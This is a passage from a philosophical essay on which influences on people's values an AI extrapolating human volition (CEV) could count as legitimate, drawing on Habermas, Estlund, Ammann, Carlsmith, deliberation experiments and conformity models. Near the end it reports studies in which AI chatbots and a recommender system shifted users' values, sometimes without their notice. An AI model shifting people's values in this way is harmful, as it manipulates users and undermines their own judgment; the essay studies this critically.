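Next, the AI has to sort the exchanges. It allows arguments, questions, accounts of what someone has seen or needs, and open appeals to self-interest. It strikes out threats, bribes, lies and orders that rest only on rank. Honest mistakes can stay because other people may challenge them. When the AI strikes something out, it has to rerun the discussion from that point, because the removed exchange may have affected what came later. If the headman threatens Ana on the second day and she goes quiet on the third, everything people said afterwards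 may have depended on her silence.

It is less obvious when the discussion should stop. Habermas says that someone who claims a statement is true is obliged to defend it against all future objections, and he imagines that people could extend the argument indefinitely. A model needs a more practical rule, though it shouldn't end the discussion because people are tired. It could end the discussion when nobody has an objection that the others haven't already heard and tried to answer, and further rounds no longer change what people think. If people still disagree then, the AI doesn't need Cohen's vote, because under CEV it acts only on wishes that cohere and can leave the rest open.

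The word "could" in the statement of the view makes it more forgiving than the reasons view. Suppose that the preacher won Ana over, but that a free and equal discussion would also have supported sharing the grain. Her new value then passes the test, even though she adopted it only because she adored the preacher. This is slightly odd for an account of legitimate influence, because her value can be legitimate even if the preacher's influence on her was not. A stricter version would keep only those changes that the modelled discussion itself brought about. That version fits joint extrapolation better, because joint extrapolation depends on which influences the AI lets into the model.

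Habermas might object that no real discussion is taking place. He wants actual people to test norms together, and an AI imagining their conversation seems close to Kant's solitary thinker, even if it imagines other people better. But the encyclopedia describes a problem with this sharp distinction. A norm may affect everyone alive and many people not yet born, so Habermas has to let the people in a real discussion imagine the views of those who are absent. In the extreme case, two people might be speaking for everybody else. It is then hard to see why their conversation has an authority that a good simulation lacks, and the more pressing worry is whether the simulation represents people accurately.

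### Many possible endings

The conditions constrain how people talk, and many different conclusions may be compatible with them. The villagers might follow every rule and decide in one run of the meeting to share everything equally, and in another to keep a reserve for the children and give the rest to the strangers. So what Yudkowsky calls the spread could be large.

Habermas can partly accept this. He thinks agreement is only a sign that a factual statement is true, but that it helps make a moral norm valid, so two communities might reasonably settle on different norms. Each community can follow its own norm, but an AI deciding how to treat the whole world may have to act on just one. And if all the permitted norms are equally good, it isn't clear why we need the discussion. Estlund observes that flipping a coin is also perfectly fair, since everyone equally lacks influence on the result.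 The reason we don't settle political questions this way is that we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

A better reply is to replace "could" with "would". The AI could run the discussion many times and keep only the conclusions that nearly every run reaches. This fits CEV's rule about coherence, but it may leave little. Habermas's example of what everyone could accept is norms expressing human rights. He separates moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions, about what makes a life good, and he expects people in a pluralistic society to keep disagreeing about the ethical ones. His theory was not meant to produce a shared answer about what to care about. The AI might conclude from it that the strangers should not be left to starve, but not whether people centuries from now should value solitude or music.

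### What people bring with them

Discussion has to start from the values people already have. Under Habermas's second principle, a norm must be acceptable to each person given her "interests and value-orientations", but these may be products of the pressures the view is supposed to exclude. If the village has always taught its women to want little, they may sincerely accept the smallest share of grain after a discussion in which nobody threatened them and everyone had a turn to speak.

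Habermas and Cohen both hold that discussion can change what people want and how they see themselves. Habermas requires participants to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, and Alexy's rules let anyone question anything. In Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, public deliberation shapes citizens' identity and interests rather than just adding up their initial preferences. Someone who can find no reason for their proposal that would persuade others may stop wanting it.

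This helps when somebody raises the question. A woman from the strangers' camp might ask why the village's women eat last, and the village's women might realize that they have never heard a good answer. But if everyone in the model had the same upbringing, nobody may think to ask. The AI can make the question more likely to come up by telling people how they came to have their values and what people elsewhere have wanted, which the clause about knowing more seems to permit anyway. The AI still can't start the discussion with people who have no values. Alexy's first rule admits those who can already speak and act, so this view offers even less guidance than the reasons view on how adults should raise a child who can't yet do so.

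Discussion also doesn't lead directly from agreement to action, as Habermas admits, because a person can see what is right and still act on other motives. Ana might leave the meeting convinced that the strangers have a claim to the grain and still not care much whether they eat. Her moral judgment would have changed, but that is only part of the value change that a month in the camp might have produced.

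### When only some of the conditions hold

If a discussion can't meet every condition, meeting as many as possible can be a mistake. Economists have known since the 1950s that when one requirement for the best outcome fails, satisfying the others may lead to a worse result than breaking some of them would. They call this the problem of the second best, and Estlund applies it to political discussion.

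Suppose the headman has secretly offered land to anyone who speaks against the strangers. The villagers who favour sharing wait politely for their turns, and the meeting hears six bribed speakers for every honest one. Someone who disrupts a few of the bribed speeches breaks the rules of good discussion but may bring the meeting closer to the decision a fair one would have reached. Estlund argues that citizens who always keep to the ideal would often let other people's violations skew the result. He therefore defends disruptive and sometimes suppressive political action in the right circumstances. He thinks the ideal discussion helps us work out what has gone wrong in real politics, but that real politics shouldn't try to copy it.

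Joshua Cohen similarly concedes, in a passage quoted in Henry Farrell's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), that powerful people may refuse to listen to reason until someone threatens them with serious consequences. He thinks the discussion that follows can still be real, just as a proof is still a proof if the mathematician needed an espresso to write it. A commenter under Farrell's post objects that fear of being hurt biases political judgment in a way that coffee can't bias a proof. The objection seems right about people who are still afraid while they deliberate, but it has less force if the threat only got them to join the discussion.

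A defender of CEV could reply to Estlund that a model can stipulate all the conditions together, so the AI never has to settle for second best. This works for time, speaking turns and facts about the grain. But sincerity, freedom from inner compulsion and readiness to listen are traits of people. The AI can stipulate them only by changing the people, and the more it changes them, the less their agreement has to do with us. If it leaves them as they are, the model meets some conditions and fails others, so Estlund's problem returns. For example, unlimited time and the right to introduce any assertion would help an insincere faction if listeners respond to the sheer number of claims, as they seemed to in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

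Estlund also doubts that the norms of ideal discussion should govern communication in general. He imagines Kurt, who uses his own money to publish his and his friends' poems, which gives him access to readers that most poets lack. Emma rejects the state altogether and won't discuss what would be best for her nation. Francis makes films that change the views of millions by working on their emotions, without making any arguments. All three violate the norms, but a society without people like them would lose a lot.

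This is a serious problem for a filter on everything that happens while a population grows up, since growing up consists mostly of stories, friendships and jokes, with very little formal discussion. The most promising solution is to apply the filter late. The AI would let the modelled people live more or less as people do, with films and poems, and then have them discuss under strict conditions which of their new values they can defend to each other. This would keep Francis's films and still give people a chance to reject how the films changed them. But it also makes the previous objection harder to avoid, since the films would already have shaped the people in that final discussion.

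### What discussion does to opinions

Real discussions can show what happens when people meet some of the ideal's conditions, though they can't test the ideal directly. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports an experiment that David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran in Colorado in 2005. They chose about 60 people, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and put them in ten groups that each came from a single city. The groups discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and a treaty on global warming, and tried to reach a joint verdict on each. Everyone also recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussions.

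On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. People within each group agreed with each other more than before, and the gap between the two cities' views widened. Researchers call this group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they started with. One explanation is that most of the arguments in such a group favour the same side, so each person hears new reasons for what she already thought. Another is that people want to be seen holding the view their group admires.

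The first explanation is awkward for both views so far, because a person who hears new arguments and moves towards them appears to be responding to reasons. As far as we know, nobody threatened the participants or stopped them from speaking. But Habermas's first condition clearly failed, since the people with the other arguments were in another city. This looks very much like Estlund's problem, in which a discussion meets most of the conditions and the missing one spoils the result.

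James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, which Delli Carpini, Cook and Jacobs (2004) mention as part of a revival of public deliberation outside universities. The organizers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and assign them to mixed small groups with trained moderators. The groups agree on questions for experts from competing sides. At the end, each participant fills in a confidential questionnaire, and the organizers don't ask the groups for a verdict.

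In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters to Texas for *America in One Room*, a long weekend of discussion about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions without attending. On many of the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats moved towards each other. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans and Democrats also came to feel more warmly about each other.

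In a 2024 follow-up, Fishkin and colleagues found that about a year after the event, participants differed from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. They attributed this to a lasting rise in political engagement. But people can become more engaged in politics without changing what they care about.

*America in One Room* might have been an unusually successful weekend, so it helps to look at many polls together. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and others studied 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, drawn from 21 deliberative polls. They found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme. If anything, the groups became very slightly more moderate. Fishkin has a stake in this result, but a tendency as strong as the one in Colorado would be hard to miss in so much data.

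The two designs differ in several ways, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters most. Mixing people with different views is the obvious candidate, but facilitation and discussion rules seem to matter even in like-minded groups. In a Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019), every group was like-minded, but only some had a facilitator and rules for good discussion. The groups that talked freely polarized, and the facilitation and rules counteracted this. Balanced information probably matters too, because it supplies arguments that nobody in the group would have thought of.

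The remaining difference, which bears on Cohen's fourth condition, is that deliberative polls don't ask for a joint verdict. This is partly because people who have to reach agreement may pressure those who are holding out. Cohen could reply that people can look for reasons everyone might accept without having to announce a common position by a deadline. This seems fair, and it suggests that a model should have people seek such reasons but record their conclusions privately.

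It also matters who talks to whom. Left to themselves, people in a modelled population would mostly talk to those they already agree with, as people do now, and many of their discussions would resemble the ones in Colorado. If the AI mixes them at random, as Fishkin does, it makes them talk to people they wouldn't have chosen. Yudkowsky wanted the model to include other people because we will spend our lives among them, but few of us will live in randomly assigned groups with a moderator.

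## The view that people must steer or endorse their own change

If an AI put the villagers into random groups with a moderator, some of them could fairly complain that nobody had asked them. This complaint matters on the third view, according to which a change in someone's values is growth when she directs it, can stop or redirect it along the way, and approves of it. If other people direct the change and she can't get out, it is something they did to her, even if they used good arguments and followed fair rules.

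This view can explain some influences that are awkward for the reasons view. Couples who fall in love over candlelight usually want to be there, could leave, and are glad of it later, so nobody has to explain how candlelight could be a reason. The view also seems to require less of the AI, which needs to know what people want to become but not which reasons are good. CEV already relies on something similar, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to check whether Fred would want a given desire to count before it works out Fred's volition.

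### Three people who learn to love jazz

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann develops a version of this view in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts. She argues mainly that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges a change by how it came about, because someone whose values have changed will judge the result by their new values.

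Her three examples all end with a love of jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his friend hears something he is missing. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he loves jazz too.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it.
- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system keeps offering videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

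Ammann considers how much each person determined the process and could slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel could have given up in any week. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology, so she did not freely choose the rest. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to love jazz, the company's profits influenced what the system recommended, and such platforms can become compulsive.

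Ammann offers this as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. Parenting is a hard case for it. People who have a child often come to care about things they had hardly noticed before, and they can't decently stop halfway. Few of us would call a parent's love illegitimate for that reason. A defender could say that the parents chose the process knowing there was no way back, but then the change is legitimate because they approved it beforehand, not because they could steer it. The child is a harder case still, since a six-month-old has almost no ability to steer how it changes.

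The other half of Ammann's claim, about preventing legitimate change, matters for CEV because an AI that removed every doubtful influence might freeze people's values where they are. Ammann illustrates how this can happen with an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Once a school measures learning by grade averages, students and teachers focus on what grades measure and stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, so they miss the experiences that could have shown them that their measure was too narrow.

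Both worries assume that human values are malleable, as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* puts it. Some people deny this because they think the values we hold for their own sake are exactly the ones we wouldn't want to lose, and that any value that changes was only a means to those. This might work for Daniel, who could say he had always valued beauty, but it is less believable for a mother who would die for a child born last year.

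### Reaching for a value you don't yet have

The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose work Ammann draws on, argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can rationally acquire a new value by acting on a partial grasp of it, and that this takes work. Her account addresses a puzzle about how anyone could steer towards a new value. If Daniel already values jazz, he has nothing to acquire, but if he doesn't, he seems to have no reason to sit through the concerts. In Callard's view, his reason for listening is a good that he can't yet fully appreciate, and he expects to understand that reason better once he has changed.

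L. A. Paul is less hopeful in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say they love it, but that you can't understand what it is like until you are one. Paul thinks having a child is similar. You can't know beforehand what the experience will be like for you, and it may change what you care about, so you can't choose by comparing how much you would value each outcome. You may prefer not to change beforehand but be glad of the change afterwards, and it isn't obvious which preferences you should act on. Paul suggests you can still choose the experience in order to discover who you would become.

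Ana's month in the camp could fit either description. She may already have felt uneasy when the village turned people away, and gone to find out what was bothering her. Or her mother may have sent her, and Ana could not have judged by anything she cared about beforehand whether to welcome the result. On Callard's account, the AI can look for signs that a person was already trying to grasp the value she later acquired.

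But saying that someone "grasps" a value implies that there is something good to grasp. Elsa may have joined the cult because she sensed that its music held a secret she was missing, and this would have felt to her much as Daniel's suspicion felt to him. The AI could not tell a first glimpse of something valuable from a clever lure without knowing what is valuable.

### When to ask for approval

It also matters when the AI asks people for their approval. Suppose views on some moral question run from 0 to 100. Wherever Ana stands, she accepts a shift of 10 points, rejects any shift of more than 30, and is undecided in between. At 0, she would refuse to move to any view above 30. But if she moves from 0 to 100 in ten steps of 10 points, she approves of each step when she takes it. At 100 she approves of where she has ended up and would refuse to return to any view below 70.

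| Who has to approve | Does the move from 0 to 100 pass? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before she starts | No, she rejects it. | She can block growth that she isn't yet able to appreciate. |
| Ana at the end | Yes. | Any change that brings its own approval with it will pass. |
| Ana at every step | Yes. | Small steps can take her anywhere. |
| All eleven Anas at once | No, the seven at 0 to 60 reject it. | She can never move more than 30 points from any of her earlier views. |

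Approval at the end is the weakest test, because some changes are self-ratifying, meaning they produce the attitudes that lead the changed person to approve of them. Elsa is grateful to the cult for teaching her about jazz. Ana, if the long meeting wore her down, may now be glad that the others kept her there. But real moral growth is self-ratifying too. A former slaveholder who has come to see slavery as a crime will be glad that he changed. So we can't reject every self-ratifying change, but approval afterwards is poor evidence for or against one.

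Someone who starts at 100 can take the same ten steps in reverse, down to 0, and approve of each one. This is a problem for requiring approval at every step, although that seems the more careful test. Two neighbours could swap positions this way, and each would think that she had grown and the other had gone wrong.

The obvious fix is to limit the total distance of the change, which gives the earliest self a veto. Yudkowsky is unsure whether the past should have one. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI acted on it. But he thinks even a very good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us, so a judge who rejected every future that horrified him would reject the good ones too.

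A person can approve of every stage of a change that most of us would dislike. Suppose a villager finds it painful to pity the strangers and asks the preacher to cure him of it. He starts the process and could stop it, and he is pleased at every stage as he cares less and less whether they eat. Defenders of the view can accept this case, since a legitimate process may lead to a bad value. But the strangers are still as hungry as before, and the villager has only arranged not to be troubled by it. Anyone who thinks this disqualifies his new attitude is judging it by something other than his control and approval.

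### Letting the changed people judge the change

When someone suggested that the AI should give more weight to wise people, Yudkowsky pointed out this circularity using a made-up word: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." To find the flongier version of you, the AI would already need the definition it was going to ask that version for. He proposed starting with improvements that don't depend on the definition, such as knowing more and thinking faster. The AI can ask what you would mean by "wisdom" after those improvements, then ask the somewhat wiser person who results, and repeat this until the answer stops changing, while keeping track of the growing distance from the real you.

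This avoids the logical circle. But it is a form of approval at every step, so it can lead as far as Ana's ten steps did. A settled answer also isn't necessarily a good one, since a person may stop at 40 or at 100 only because she no longer wants to move. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may settle into different "self-consistent attractors", end points that are each the best by their own standard. He doesn't mind this much, as long as we end up somewhere nice to live. But the people at each end point would probably describe their own as nice.

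The same thing can happen when a whole population chooses which influences should shape it, as CEV allows. Suppose the AI has to decide whether to include the preacher's sermons in its model of the village. If it runs the model with the sermons, the villagers grow devout and want them included. If it runs the model without them, the villagers grow up wary of preachers and want the sermons left out. Neither population is making a mistake by its own standards, but each endorses the choice the AI made before asking.

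The two runs might agree about some influences. People who have grown up under constant threats often want them to stop, and people who have grown up without threats usually don't want any. If both populations reject an influence, the AI has a fairly good reason to leave it out. But this is unlikely to settle much about sermons, schools or customs, because these tend to make people fond of them.

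Growing up together also makes steering harder. Ana can decide whether to take her next step, but she can't decide where the rest of the village goes, and she is responding in large part to the other villagers' views. So every villager could freely choose each of her own steps without anyone having chosen the village's overall direction.

### A novel that turns altruists into egoists

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that the novel would convert you too. After reading it, you would believe it had shown you a more compelling way of life, but now it looks to you more like brainwashing. If an idealized version of you determines what you really value, should that version have read the book?

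Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the idealization. One is to ignore your attitudes and pick a procedure on other grounds, most plausibly one that gives you full information. That would presumably include the novel. But a fully informed version of you would be very strange. Carlsmith pictures a "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate flowing mirrors and can't explain why to the real Joe, who would prefer happy puppies. Knowing all the facts also doesn't settle what to do when your values conflict. If we add further ideals, such as empathy or a cool head, we make value judgments of our own.

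Another option is to use the procedure you favour now, so if you don't want to be the sort of person who reads the novel, your idealized self won't read it. This fits the spirit of the steering view, but many people are as torn about how to reflect as about everything else, and some would choose a procedure that kept them permanently ignorant. This option also treats your present opinion about procedures as infallible, although people sometimes turn against a way of thinking when they see that it would make them lose something they cherish.

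The remaining option is to use the procedure you would favour if you were idealized, which is like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Carlsmith says self-ratification is "too cheap". Someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. You could ask a group of imaginary copies of yourself to spend a thousand years checking each step, but you might want more copies to check the checkers, and there is no natural place to stop.

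Carlsmith concludes that none of these hypothetical selves has authority over you unless you grant it. You can treat them as advisers, but at some point you have to choose who to be, and you can't settle that by learning what you would have chosen. This is attractive as advice to a person but less useful to an AI that has to act before people have chosen, although CEV does let the AI leave some options open.

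### How the desire arose

Several philosophers have tried to repair the endorsement test by looking at a desire's history. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is your own if you paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if you had paid attention. He also required that nothing inhibit your reflection and that you not be irrational or deceiving yourself.

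This works well for Elsa, who would probably have objected if she had understood the drugs and the techniques while she could still think clearly. It also works for Ana at the meeting, who would have seen after a night's sleep that the others were wearing her down. It doesn't settle the case of the novel, because the new egoist can study every stage of his conversion and find nothing to resist, while the altruist he used to be would have resisted as soon as he saw where the book was leading. And a devout cult member may admire the techniques that converted her. To exclude her, we must say that the cult is still inhibiting her reflection, so we need an account of healthy reflection that doesn't depend on whether she is satisfied with her own.

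Other philosophers start from adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts this kind of adjustment with deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might. He also suggests that preferences we learn from experience tend to last when our circumstances change back, while adaptive ones tend to reverse.

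An AI with a good enough model could predict whether the village women who sincerely accept the smallest share of grain would still want so little after ten years in which there was plenty and nobody expected them to eat last. If they would ask for more, their earlier contentment probably shouldn't guide the AI. But if they wouldn't, they may really care little about food, or their adaptation may be too deep for ten years to undo.

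Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objects to treating women like these as if they couldn't govern their own lives, because many of them are making shrewd bargains in bad conditions. For Khader, a preference is suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, when she formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and when she would probably revise it if she could examine it under better conditions. This is a sensible guide for an aid worker deciding when to start a conversation, but to use it, the AI would have to start with some idea of what flourishing is.

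David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020) relies on a theory of justice instead. Enoch argues that a preference isn't autonomous if an injustice helped cause it in the right way. This explains what is wrong in the women's case without criticizing their reasoning, and it gives us no reason to object to the fox's preference. But like Klenk's account of manipulated behaviour, it doesn't cover bad luck. If the women want little because of a long drought that was nobody's fault, Enoch's test doesn't count against their preference, but we might still hesitate to use it to decide how much an AI gives them. People also disagree about what justice requires, which is one of the disagreements CEV is supposed to help with.

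### Two studies of people using AI

Sharma and colleagues wrote instructions for an AI classifier to tell learning from distortion, and used it on Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The instructions count a value judgment as actually distorted only if the user took a moral stance from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. They exclude "genuine moral learning", in which a user thinks about what the AI said and feels that the new view represents her, even if it differs from her old one. They list pushing back and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me" as signs of learning.

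The researchers found no distorted value judgments of this kind among the 1.5 million conversations. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users regretted actions they had taken under the AI's influence in 0.018%. They warn that the zero doesn't show that nothing happened, since people may regret a change later without telling the AI. The coding rule also can't detect a self-ratifying change. If Claude talked someone into a new value and she was grateful for it, there would be no regret for the classifier to detect. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs also appeared to go on believing them, but the researchers could ask whether those beliefs were false, and they had no similar check for values.

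Users' ratings didn't help much either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average where there was evidence of distorted value judgments or actions, but the researchers had identified those cases by looking for regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

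It is also hard to say who was steering. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments. Users nearly always asked for the AI's moral verdict, on questions such as whether they had been wrong or how a partner had behaved, and they rarely pushed back. They were in control in the sense that they started the conversation and could have ended it at any time, but they used that control to hand the judgment to the AI. Sharma and colleagues don't think deferring is always bad, and point out that children appropriately defer to their parents.

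People can also direct a conversation without noticing how it affects them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the AI to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

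Compared with the people who only read the summary, those who had a conversation moved towards "personal focus", which means giving more weight to one's own success and freedom relative to other people and tradition. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire rated from 1 to 6, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mostly from values related to power and achievement. How much people liked or trusted the AI didn't predict how far they moved.

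By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing. So Rahman and colleagues probably changed which values were on people's minds, not what they cared about in the long run. Still, the participants had typed their own questions and reached their own conclusions, and the researchers hadn't yet told them that the study was about shifts in their values. They couldn't approve of the shift or correct it before they wrote their advice. In a model where people grow up together, that advice would influence somebody else even after its writer had drifted back.

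## The view that legitimate influences are those that lead to moral truth

On the fourth view, the advice-writers' unnoticed shift in values should be judged mainly by whether it brought them closer to the right answer. An influence belongs in the extrapolation if it reliably moves people towards correct moral views. It doesn't have to offer reasons, follow the rules of fair discussion or have anyone's consent.

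We already judge many other sources of belief this way. If an experienced nurse senses that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and she is usually right, the doctors should listen to her. They should be warier of a colleague who argues brilliantly but has a poor record. Likewise, Ana's month in the camp may be a legitimate influence even though nobody there gives her an argument. An argument may be an illegitimate influence if people who follow arguments of that kind usually go wrong, such as those a hungry villager who argues well can find for keeping the grain.

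This view handles early moral teaching well, which was a problem for the other three views. If teaching small children to care about other people's hunger helps them judge moral questions more accurately as adults, the AI should keep it. The view also explains why Ana's approval of each of her ten steps wasn't enough, since at most one direction leads to the truth.

A reliable influence can still occasionally produce a false belief, so on this view the legitimacy of a kind of influence depends on its record over many questions. The influence must also track the truth, not just be right by luck. It tracks the truth if it leads people to a belief because the belief is correct, and would have led them to a different one had the truth been different. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you discover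 that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. One species of baobab is native to Australia, but the pill would have produced the belief even if none were. Once you know about the pill, you have no grounds for the belief, even though it is true.

If the AI already knew the right moral answers, it wouldn't need to extrapolate anything, so it has to check an influence's record without them. This may be possible, because we can often spot a bad instrument without knowing the correct reading. A scale is broken if it shows a different weight every time you step on it, and we discount a witness if one side has paid him. Such checks work better for ruling out bad influences than for identifying good ones, since a scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong.

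### Why improve people's judgment at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that the natural reason for consulting improved versions of people is that they are better at detecting something independent of them. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because a watch that works properly is more likely to show the actual time. But if whatever your watch showed became the correct time, you would have no reason to check the battery. Similarly, we have an obvious reason to inform people before asking what they value if informed people's values are evidence of what is valuable. But if informed people's valuing something is what makes it valuable, Enoch thinks it is unclear why we shouldn't just ask people as they are.

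This is awkward for CEV if its standard of correctness is "volitional all the way down". A defender could reply that people's present wishes give terrible answers, but then she is choosing the procedure for its results. Enoch considers that ad hoc, and it resembles the tampering Yudkowsky forbids.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies on behalf of those who think a person's desires determine what is good for her. To find out which ice cream you like best, you might clean your palate between flavours and make sure you are equally hungry for each. You can do this without assuming that there is a correct favourite, and whoever designs the test needn't know which flavour will win. The precautions give you an accurate idea of what you are choosing between. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't a desire for that thing as it is, so even someone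 who denies independent facts about value has a reason to prefer informed desires.

This seems right, and it supports the clause about knowing more. It would also support Ana's month in the camp, which shows her what hunger is like, and count against the all-night meeting, which doesn't. But Sobel is defending a theory of what is good for the person who has the desires. Ana has to decide what the village owes other people, and an accurate forecast of how sharing would feel to her doesn't settle that. It also isn't clear why an accurate forecast should require growing up with anyone.

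Sobel had earlier pointed out another difficulty, that some experiences can prevent you from having others. You can't sample every possible first kiss, because after one you have already kissed somebody. Enoch was not persuaded by the reply and answered it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He does allow one exception, for people who think our ordinary moral concepts are confused and propose replacing them with something more workable. They can consistently build idealization into the replacement.

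### Getting better without a fixed target

Philip Kitcher offers another way to hold the view without believing in independent moral facts. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats morality as a social technology that early human groups developed because their members had too little sympathy for one another to live together peacefully. A moral code improves when it solves the problems of living together better, just as a tool can improve without approaching some perfect tool. Kitcher then defines moral truth in terms of progress, so that a moral claim is true if people would adopt it through progressive changes and keep it through all later ones.

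On this version, an influence is legitimate if it reliably helps people solve the problems that morality exists to solve. This is easier to investigate than whether an influence leads people to moral facts that don't depend on human concerns. For example, an AI could check whether a rule about grain during a famine prevents raids and keeps people alive.

But someone has to decide whose problems count. If the villagers don't regard the strangers' hunger as their problem, a high wall may solve every problem they care about. Kitcher's later *Moral Progress* (2021) gives a large role to discussions that include everyone affected. Those discussions would include the strangers, which answers the objection but brings his position much closer to the second view.

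### Copying the majority

People acquire most of their values from other people, so whether those values improve depends largely on whether copying tends to spread better views. In research on cultural evolution, a "transmission bias" is a regular tendency in whom or what people copy. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built mathematical models of several such biases in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

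*Conformity in mate choice* explains that, in these models, a conformist is more likely to adopt the majority view than someone who copies others at random. If 60% of the village favours sharing, copying a villager at random would give Ana a 60% chance of favouring it too, so she is a conformist only if her chance is higher than 60%.

Suppose each young villager looks at three adults chosen at random. If all three agree, she adopts their view. If two of the three favour sharing, she would favour it with probability 2/3 without any bias, and conformity raises this to 2/3 + D/3, where D measures how strong the conformity is. If only one of them favours sharing, conformity lowers her chance from 1/3 to 1/3 − D/3. Averaging over every possible trio gives Boyd and Richerson's rule:

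p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of people who hold a view in one generation and p′ is the share in the next. The last factor is positive when most people hold the view and negative when most don't. With D = 0.5, a view that 60% of people hold rises to 62.4%, and a view that 40% hold falls to 37.6%. After twelve generations, about 99% hold the first view and fewer than 1% hold the second. This happens whichever view is true, because the formula doesn't include truth.

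Later results look worse for minority views. In *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission* (2021), Denton, Liberman and Feldman let D vary at random from one generation to the next, so that people sometimes favoured the rarer view. They proved that a view that starts below one half still never rises above it. In *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (2022), they considered more than two views, again with three role models. The most common view then takes over even without a majority. If 40% of villagers want to keep the grain and the rest split evenly between two plans for sharing it, everyone eventually wants to keep it.

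Conformity works well when the people being copied have evidence of their own, which may help explain why people evolved to copy like this. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) describes simulations in which individuals first copied others and then looked for themselves at which of two behaviours suited their environment. Their observations were often misleading but right more often than wrong, so the common behaviour was usually the better one. Natural selection favoured conformity under a very broad range of conditions. Henrich and Boyd's colleague John Tooby had worried that strong conformity would preserve harmful beliefs after a sudden change, when the useful new belief was still rare. The simulations included such changes, and conformity still evolved.

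The worry still applies to morality, where a correct new view may have very few supporters. With D = 0.5, conformity alone would cut a view's share of the population from 5% to 2.9% in one generation. If, after each round of copying, one in ten of the people with the wrong view correct it through their own experience, the correct view spreads to everyone, however few people start with it. If only one in twenty correct it, a correct view that starts out rare gets stuck at about 15%. So even when some people learn from experience, the population as a whole may never act on what they have learned.

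In Henrich and Boyd's simulation, "better" also means better for survival. A month of hunger gives clearer evidence about which plants are safe to eat than about moral questions such as what people owe strangers.

Moral opinions often lie on a scale, and earlier models of conformity assumed that people move towards the average. In such a model, if half the village wanted to give the strangers everything and half wanted to give them nothing, people would settle on a compromise nobody had proposed. Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordered traits*, instead measure a position's popularity by how close it is to the positions other people hold, and find that the population need not end up centred on its original average. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, report that a model in which people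 prefer clusters of common opinions often fits data on human decisions better than averaging does. So if the right answer lies between two camps, conformity may keep people away from it.

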